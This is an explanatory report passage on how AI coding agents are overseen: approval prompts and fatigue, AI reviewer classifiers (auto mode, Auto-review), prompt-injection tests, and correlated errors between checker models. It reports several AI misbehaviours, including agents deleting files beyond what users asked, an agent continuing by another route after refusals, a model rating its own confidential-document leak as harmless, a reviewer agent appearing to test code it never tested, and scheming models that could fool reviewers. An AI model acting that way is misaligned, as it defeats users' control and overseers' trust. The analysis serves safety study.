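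The Codex prompt at least contained the information the user needed, but other prompts don't. A request to approve `python3 setup.py` is short and looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent run actions without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information to judge the action (some reports involved both). These reports show ways approval can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people rarely publish a report when they catch a bad command.

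### Most prompts get a yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's own coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Like a low override rate, a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands an agent runs are harmless. People's settings are better evidence of how closely they review commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

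As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. These two kinds of rule are almost equivalent, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

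For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle agents' permission requests. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people tend to overstate their diligence. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

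Most practitioners (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges. This is sensible, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` can run harmful code.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some tools use people's past decisions to predict what they will allow. If a programmer approved 40 requests in a row one afternoon because a deadline was close, such a tool could turn those approvals into a standing permission.

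### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor, and they worked in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier screens the agent's actions.

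The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring every command to pass both the tester and auto mode would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. The testers added little because they caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

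Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention from answering many approval prompts. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along, which could explain some of the drop.

Fatigue can't be the main problem in this test, however, because testers missed 83% of dangerous commands even when fresh. If they had all stayed that alert, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Most of the failure must have come from something else, such as hard-to-read commands, a habit of approving carried over from earlier work, or having nothing to lose.

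That last possibility is the test's most serious limitation. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also sells auto mode, and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and auto mode blocked.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. The catch rate for programmers on their own projects could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times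 higher before anyone could rely on it.

### Do clearer or fewer prompts help?

People did much better in an experiment where every prompt described the action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the user's goals and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

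One group approved or denied every action, spending about eight seconds on each. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

This doesn't mean that plain language would raise the programmers' catch rate from 13.6% to 60%. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were overreach, and they didn't have to read any code. The harm was also milder. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many of them may have welcomed. Even so, the result suggests that people can judge a request better when they can see what it will do.

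Asking people about fewer actions didn't help. For a second group, an AI model first screened the actions, allowing eight and passing the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach. People still approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action, a difference too small to be meaningful with groups of this size.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories such as spending money. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved 67% of the overreach they saw. They averaged only 10.9 prompts, so their greater leniency wasn't due to seeing more of them. Having set rules may have made them feel protected already, but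 the experiment can't establish this. (Yan also recruited some of this group separately, after the random assignment had ended.)

### How asking more can protect less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when one person's attention runs out. A guard, which is software that scores how risky each action is, either lets the action run or escalates it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r*, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of reviews done so far:

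r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches everything in the first C reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. If C is 50, reliability is 100% at the 50th review, 80% at the 60th, 50% at the 75th and 20% from the 90th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. With C at 50, escalating every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 72% of actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through.

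Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the result. When the guard escalates all 125 actions, the last 35 reach an exhausted reviewer who catches only one dangerous action in five. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, the reviewer would miss about 36% of them, close to Turan's figure. If the guard escalates only 90 actions, the reviewer never reaches that point of exhaustion and would miss about 18% of the dangerous actions escalated. The guard also lets a few dangerous actions run without review, which brings the total missed to 22%.

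The guard has to choose well for this to work. If it let 35 actions run at random, about 41% of the dangerous ones would get through, which is worse than escalating everything. The best escalation rate also depends on the reviewer's capacity:

| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
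| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's study is a simulation that assumes fatigue instead of measuring it in people. The results all come from one small set of deliberately difficult actions, which Turan labelled. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break or hands over to a colleague. With a capacity (C) of 50, three fresh reviewers with about 42 actions each would catch every dangerous action, and a lower capacity would require more reviewers. The model is therefore an argument against sending every action to one person, but it doesn't rule out having people review them all.

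The model also assumes that fresh reviewers catch everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at their best. If real reviewers are closer to those testers, limiting the number of prompts can prevent only the drop from 17% to 5%, and would not help reviewers catch the 83% they missed at the start.

### Give up the prompts or change the agent?

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and engineer at Amazon Security, thinks human approval of each action fails as a safeguard. "Humans are not terribly consistent," he told The Register (*Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, June 2026). He compares reviewers to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but grow lax after weeks of false ones, until they miss a real emergency. According to The Next Web's report on the interview, he expects people to go from good to poor at approving agents' actions "pretty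 quickly".

Amazon instead makes whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs record that it acted on behalf of a particular person. Responsibility alone doesn't stop a bad command, so Amazon also prohibits some destructive actions outright, caps each agent's privileges and sets narrower limits for each task. Brandwine doesn't claim any of this is foolproof.

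Amazon still uses some human review. After a series of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes, it added reviews of such changes by senior engineers, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. (Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools.) This is compatible with Brandwine's view, because an engineer who reviews a finished change makes one decision, with time to think, instead of 200 along the way.

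Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also think that current approval prompts fail, but in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) they blame the way companies build agents. An agent reports its work in its own order and at its own speed, and leaves the user to keep track of the plan, the tools and the possible consequences. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because this kind of supervision wears down the attention and skill it depends on. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, it may also make later models worse, by teaching them to produce more of the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired users approve.

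Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest giving the agent clear limits within which it needs no approval, and having it present related changes as a finished batch instead of interrupting for each one. They also suggest that organisations give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, plant errors for them to catch, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way can become workplace surveillance. They draw on research into older kinds of automation and don't test all these measures together on people who supervise agents.

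They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. That seems right, and the available figures don't suggest that practice helps. Anthropic's testers got worse during a session, and a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had become less careful over time.

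Zhong and colleagues built software that lets users review an agent's file changes in batches. It keeps the changes separate from the real files until the user has seen and accepted them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, and the real files stayed intact in all 11. In three of these tasks, the agent mistook the damage for normal behaviour, as when a deployment script deleted the source folder, so the user would have had to notice it. No human reviewers took part, so how often users would notice such damage is unknown. On 112 routine tasks, the software interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it.

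Holding changes back works only if they can be undone. Reading a password can't be undone, so the software still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. An agent that is refused permission may try another route. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. Brandwine describes the same problem with an agent trying to delete a database, and says that explaining why the action is forbidden works much better than just forbidding it. A firm limit on what the agent can access is safer than either, because it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets a refusal.

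The evidence so far supports Brandwine's view of long runs of prompts for single commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make a good case that design matters, since Yan's participants stopped most overreaching actions when they could understand the requests. But they still let about two in five through, so even a readable prompt shouldn't be the only safeguard against serious harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

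### Are plans easier to judge than actions?

The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans in a way they don't with single commands. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, before the work starts, and it concerns what the user wants done, which they already know. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because it would take too long or because they have changed their mind, so the rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. To find out, someone would have to repeat Anthropic's test with a harmful step hidden in a plan.

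A good plan also doesn't guarantee good actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Zhong and colleagues' reports include agents that deleted files the user had asked them to archive or rename. In the benefits office, a programmer could approve a sensible plan to correct the payslip software and "remove old test data", and the agent could then mistake real claimants' records for test data and delete them. Denying the agent access to the real records would prevent this.

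## Can AI agents review themselves or one another?

AI agents can usefully review one another, but different models often miss the same errors, and a model is too lenient when it judges work it has just produced.

Suppose the coding agent at the benefits office has written a fix for the payslip fault. The office could use self-review, asking the agent in the same conversation whether the fix is safe. It could instead open a new conversation with the same model, show it only the fix, and ask it only to approve or reject the fix. Or it could give that job to a different model, perhaps from another company. The last two options use *reviewer agents*, which are separate models or model calls that approve or block another agent's actions.

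### Why self-review is too lenient

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how ten language models judge their own code and actions. In the baseline, the work appeared in a new conversation as if the user had supplied it. In a second setting, it appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In a third, the model produced the work and rated it in a single response.

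In one test, researchers asked models to rate how likely their code was to be correct, and ran the code to see whether it worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working piece of code gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. The AUROC was 0.99 when the models rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was their previous reply, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in one go. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for broken code.

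Models could be much more likely to approve work when it was their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code if they had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Shifts toward a higher risk rating were five to ten times rarer.

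Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. The bias was strongest when the model really had just produced the work, so it is easy to overlook in testing. A company that tested self-review on code from another model could measure an AUROC of 0.99 and expect the same in use, where it would get about 0.9. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. The tasks were short and simple, though, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the bias in long sessions with current agents is unknown.

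Khullar and colleagues found that moving the work to a new conversation largely avoids the bias. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives weaker support for this remedy. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors that Song had planted in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%. That was well above the 21.7% for a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly different from the 27.1% for a first review there.

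The two results may be compatible. Song added the errors after the model had written the material, so the model wasn't judging its own mistakes, the case in which Khullar and colleagues found the most bias. Even in a new conversation, the reviewer in Song's experiment found only 27% of the planted errors.

### Auto-review, from request to refusal

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, describes what happens next:

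1. Codex asks to take an action outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website.
2. The request goes to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. This reviewer sees the exact action, the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't see Codex's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing context but can't change anything.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses the action and gives a reason.
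4. After a refusal, Codex must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. It may not pursue the same result by a workaround.
5. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the software interrupts Codex.

The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the AI reviewer, which can refuse again, overruling the user, if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

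*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses separate agents to carry out a task and to review the actions involved. The main agent's training rewards finishing the task, so it may treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and OpenAI can test and improve that decision separately. The two agents therefore have different aims, but they can still miss similar problems.

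The team also published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

The user faced 3 prompts instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. This largely removes the problem of approval fatigue, since almost anyone can give three requests proper attention. But the user sees a request only if the reviewer has refused it, so any harmful action among the 713 approvals would have run without human review.

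OpenAI's evaluations give some idea of how often that might happen:

| What the reviewer judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests from OpenAI staff's sessions | Approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping what the user wanted | Refused 90.3% |
| Synthetic cases of an agent following hostile instructions | Refused 99.3% |
| Sessions from the hard part of a monitoring benchmark | Refused at least one action in 96.1% |

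The hostile instructions in the third row are *prompt injections*, which an attacker hides in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack. It drops to 90.2% when other kinds are included, such as deleting or tampering with data, although OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block.

If all seven refusals in the snapshot were right, and the reviewer catches real overstepping as often as synthetic overstepping, it would miss about one harmful request for every nine it stops. That is less than one miss in the snapshot's 10,000 actions, but a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day would have about 750 misses a day. This is only a rough estimate, because real cases could be easier or harder to spot than synthetic ones.

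Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Red-teaming, in which people or AI systems deliberately try to make a safeguard fail, found cases where the reviewer wrongly approved commands. Auto-review also isn't meant to protect against *scheming*, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model might make a request that looks harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. Most of the snapshot's actions took place there. OpenAI therefore recommends other kinds of monitoring as well, including of the model's reasoning.

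### What Anthropic's classifier doesn't see

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code also replaces most approval prompts with an AI reviewer. It is now widely used. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version released earlier in the year. Claude could read and search files without review. It could also edit files inside the project without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits with version control. A classifier, itself a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), reviewed almost everything else, including shell commands.

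The classifier saw the user's messages and the exact actions the agent proposed. Anthropic withheld the agent's own explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withheld the results of the agent's earlier actions, since hostile instructions might be hidden there. (A separate check scanned those results before the agent read them.)

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Auto-review's reviewer sees both the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions. An agent's explanation is a poor basis for independent judgement, for the same reason that a caseworker shouldn't rely on the AI's summary of a file. Results are more useful, because without them the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that ID or invented it. Even so, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic let it see both. Anthropic has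 since given it a few facts that don't depend on the agent's account, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination.

The classifier first ran a quick yes-or-no filter that leaned towards blocking. If the filter flagged an action, the model considered the same information again in a second stage, with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real *overeager* actions, where an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed actions in return for far fewer interruptions.

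In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode may be worse than manual review for people who carefully check every action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user, or the process ends if the agent is running without one.

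Anthropic's later results are better, including the 89% block rate in the test with 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught.

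Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how auto mode and Auto-review handle prompt injections, using versions available in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude with no reviewer at all, which gave auto mode almost nothing to stop. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review appears to have prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which could change the comparison.

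### How reviewer agents do in outside tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks. The system missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. Many actions never reached the classifier, but it also missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones it did evaluate and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the choice of tasks and don't see a contradiction. The test was also run in April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

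Auto mode's miss rate therefore depends heavily on the cases and the version tested. An office that wants to know how its reviewer agent will perform has to test the agent on cases like those the office handles, as it would with caseworkers.

Like a human approver, a reviewer agent may fail because the text of a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that first runs the command in an isolated environment with no network access, then gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state and tells the agent that proposed the command why.

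They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode, with substitute models | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' approver without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
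| The same approver with the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

(The auto mode figure comes from a test that used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so it isn't a miss rate for the product Anthropic sells.) Without the report, the approver could prevent harm only by treating everything as suspicious, but with it the same model could distinguish most dangerous commands from harmless ones. Better evidence produced this gain, which is much larger than the gains from most designs for human reviewers.

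Wu and colleagues also tested Zhong and colleagues' software, which stages an agent's file changes for later review. The software showed the agent a summary of its own changes and left the agent to undo any damage, with no human check at the end. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. In 36 of the 102 runs, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those ended in harm. Evidently, an agent can fail to correct harmful changes even after seeing a summary of them.

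Running a command in an isolated environment first also has limits. The program may behave differently the next time it runs, and nobody can take back a message it has sent outside that environment. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who know how their system works.

Reviewer agents can also be too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 300 short programs, which it was allowed to run. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18.2%. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own "fix" and ran only that. Someone checking the logs of those 168 reviews would see that the agent had run a test, even though it hadn't tested the program under review.

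### Do two models make different mistakes?

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they tend to miss the same actions, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

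P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

This is the rule used earlier for a caseworker and an AI, with the covariance written out. Here ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two variables that are 1 when a checker misses and 0 when it doesn't. If each checker misses 10% of dangerous actions and the correlation is 0.25, the probability that both miss is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0325. Of 1,000 dangerous actions, about 33 would get past both checkers, compared with 10 if their misses were uncorrelated. The second checker would still be worth having, since 100 would get past the first one alone.

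A correlation of 0.25 between models' errors is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, judge whether fixed claims were true. After adjusting for some models' habit of answering "yes", they found that pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.25 in which false claims they accepted. The models weren't reviewing agents' actions, so the figure could differ for reviewer agents. The researchers expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work.

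Correlation matters more as checkers improve:

| Each checker misses | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, at a correlation of 0.25 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 2 times |
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 3 times |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.4% | 6 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.26% | 26 times |

An organisation that multiplies the miss rates of two excellent checkers will therefore greatly underestimate how often both miss the same error. More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

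The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as ρ in the formula, because ρ depends on how often the models are wrong on the same cases.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used another measure, which compares how much two models agree with how much their accuracy alone would make them agree. Across 130 models, similarity again rose with capability. AI judges also favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of such questions (41% against 51%). Both 2025 studies cover models that are now old, so they are better evidence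 of the trend than of its present size.

Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their text, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second way of reading the internal activity showed no reduction. Accuracy mattered more. In the formula, two checkers with 10% miss rates both miss 4.2% of errors at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. Halving each checker's miss rate would reduce the share to 2.0%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

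*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later experiment on code and documents, had similar results. It reused the 150 planted errors and added reviewers from OpenAI and Google. Together, one review by the original model in a new conversation and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the gain may have come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The experiment was small, and even the best pairing missed more than 40% of the errors.

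Models can also share a mistake because they rely on the same faulty source. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), AI reviewers checked code for security flaws using notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. Notes that wrongly described code as safe cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the reviewers tended to check them. This pattern closely resembles automation bias in people. Having the model verify each note in a separate call restored 12 points of accuracy for one model, but another model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

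Anyone relying on a second opinion should also check that the reviewer received the work. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026), one company's model reviewed another's answers to 20 programming tasks, and an AI judge considered the criticism important in 8. The researchers found that an earlier version of their software would have recorded a clean review even if only 1% of the material had reached the reviewer. They now count a review only if the software can confirm that everything arrived and the reviewer finished properly.

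### What people still decide

With an AI reviewer in place, people mostly set rules and deal with exceptions. They choose which folders and websites an agent can use freely, and they can edit the policy the reviewer applies. Anthropic also lets organisations list actions that auto mode must never approve, even if a user asks. A mistake in the policy affects every action it covers.

People also handle some refusals, such as the three in OpenAI's snapshot, and they investigate problems afterwards. At OpenAI, when security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI agent examines the logs, including the original request and any approvals, and passes its analysis to the security team (OpenAI, 2026). The team decides whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake or something serious. Here too, people depend on an AI's account of what another AI did, so they also need access to the logs.

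The user's decisions on the three escalated requests can count as human review, provided that the user examined each request and could decide either way. The 713 approvals can't, because no person looked at the requested actions before they ran. Writing the policy doesn't count either, because that happened before any of the requests existed, and the UK regulator has already rejected a similar argument for counting the designers of recruitment software. If the benefits office let a reviewer agent approve refusals of benefit, the refusals the agent approved would be solely automated decisions.

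People could still have control in a broader sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control through a system's design, and an organisation that sets the limits, tests the reviewer and can stop the agent has a good deal of that control. Such an organisation may also be safer than one whose staff click through 720 prompts, but its own staff can't vouch for approvals that no person examined.

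## Can reviewing a few cases safeguard the rest?

Reviewing a small share of cases can show how often a system is wrong and catch many of its errors, but it can't correct errors in cases nobody reads. An organisation can choose cases at random to measure the error rate, or use the AI's own scores to choose the cases most likely to contain errors. In mathematics and some software, people can instead check a short statement of what a proof must show and have a program check the proof.

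### What 598 clean files show

Suppose the benefits office upgrades its software and wants evidence that it is now wrong on fewer than 0.5% of files. Experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of files without seeing the AI's answers, then investigate every disagreement. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random files contain no errors is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 0.5%, this chance falls just below 5% at 598 files. An office that checks 598 files and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%.

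The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of 598 files supports the same claim whether it is drawn from the 250,000 files the office handles in a year or from 25 million. A small batch needs fewer, about 450 for a single day's 1,000 files. At 15 minutes per file, reviewing the sample takes about 150 hours, compared with 62,500 hours to decide the whole year's files again.

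A fixed percentage, such as the 10% that the European Data Protection Supervisor gives as an example, is therefore a poor way to choose the sample size. Ten per cent of 250,000 files is far more than the office needs. But 10% of 200 files is only 20, and finding no errors in those 20 rules out only error rates above about 14%.

The test is hard to pass. Software that is wrong on 0.4% of files meets the standard, but a sample of 598 of its files would contain no errors only about 9% of the time. The office could plan to allow one error, but it would then need a sample of about 950.

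The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only a share *c*, the chance of a clean result becomes (1 − *cp*)ⁿ. Auditors who catch half of the errors can support only a 1% bound with 598 clean files, and would need 1,197 to restore the 0.5% bound. The office can use seeded errors to estimate *c*.

### What a sample can't protect

An error rate just under 0.5% still allows almost 1,250 wrong decisions a year. A claimant wrongly refused by the software has about a 1 in 418 chance of being sampled. Wrongly refused claimants outside the sample benefit only if the auditors recognise a pattern and the office searches its old files for it.

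A low average error rate can also hide a high one in a small group. If 1,000 of the year's claimants have an unusual tenancy and the software gets every one of them wrong, they make up only 0.4% of the files, and there is a 9% chance that the sample contains none of them. The office has to sample these claimants separately to assess them reliably. It also has to keep sampling, because it can't use a clean result from March to judge software that was updated in April.

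Reviewing a sample is even less likely to catch rare disasters. Imagine a company whose AI agents take 10 million actions a day, one in a million of which destroys something irreplaceable. That is ten disasters a day, but an auditor who read 598 random actions daily would find one about every four and a half years. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would have to review about 3 million actions without finding a disaster, which would take 25,000 hours at 30 seconds each. Finding a disaster afterwards also wouldn't restore what was destroyed, so a firm limit on what agents can access is a much better protection.

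### Letting a score choose the cases

In *triage*, the AI's score determines how much human attention a case gets. The score may estimate a risk, such as the chance that a patient has cancer, or the AI's confidence in its own answer. The organisation sets a threshold, and cases above it get a closer look.

This saves work only if the errors or dangers are concentrated above the threshold. They weren't concentrated there in the 125 deliberately difficult agent actions that Turan used to model tired reviewers. The only threshold that let no dangerous action through also sent practically every safe one to a person. Scores also leave out how much an error would matter. The University of Kent suggests asking what would happen if the system were wrong, and how easily someone could spot and correct the error. By that standard, a refusal that could make someone lose their home may deserve human review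 even if the software assigns it a high confidence score.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for triage comes from breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either double reading or reading with AI support.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had to read the image before turning the marks on. They could disagree with the software, and called back only 39% of the women it placed in its very highest risk category.

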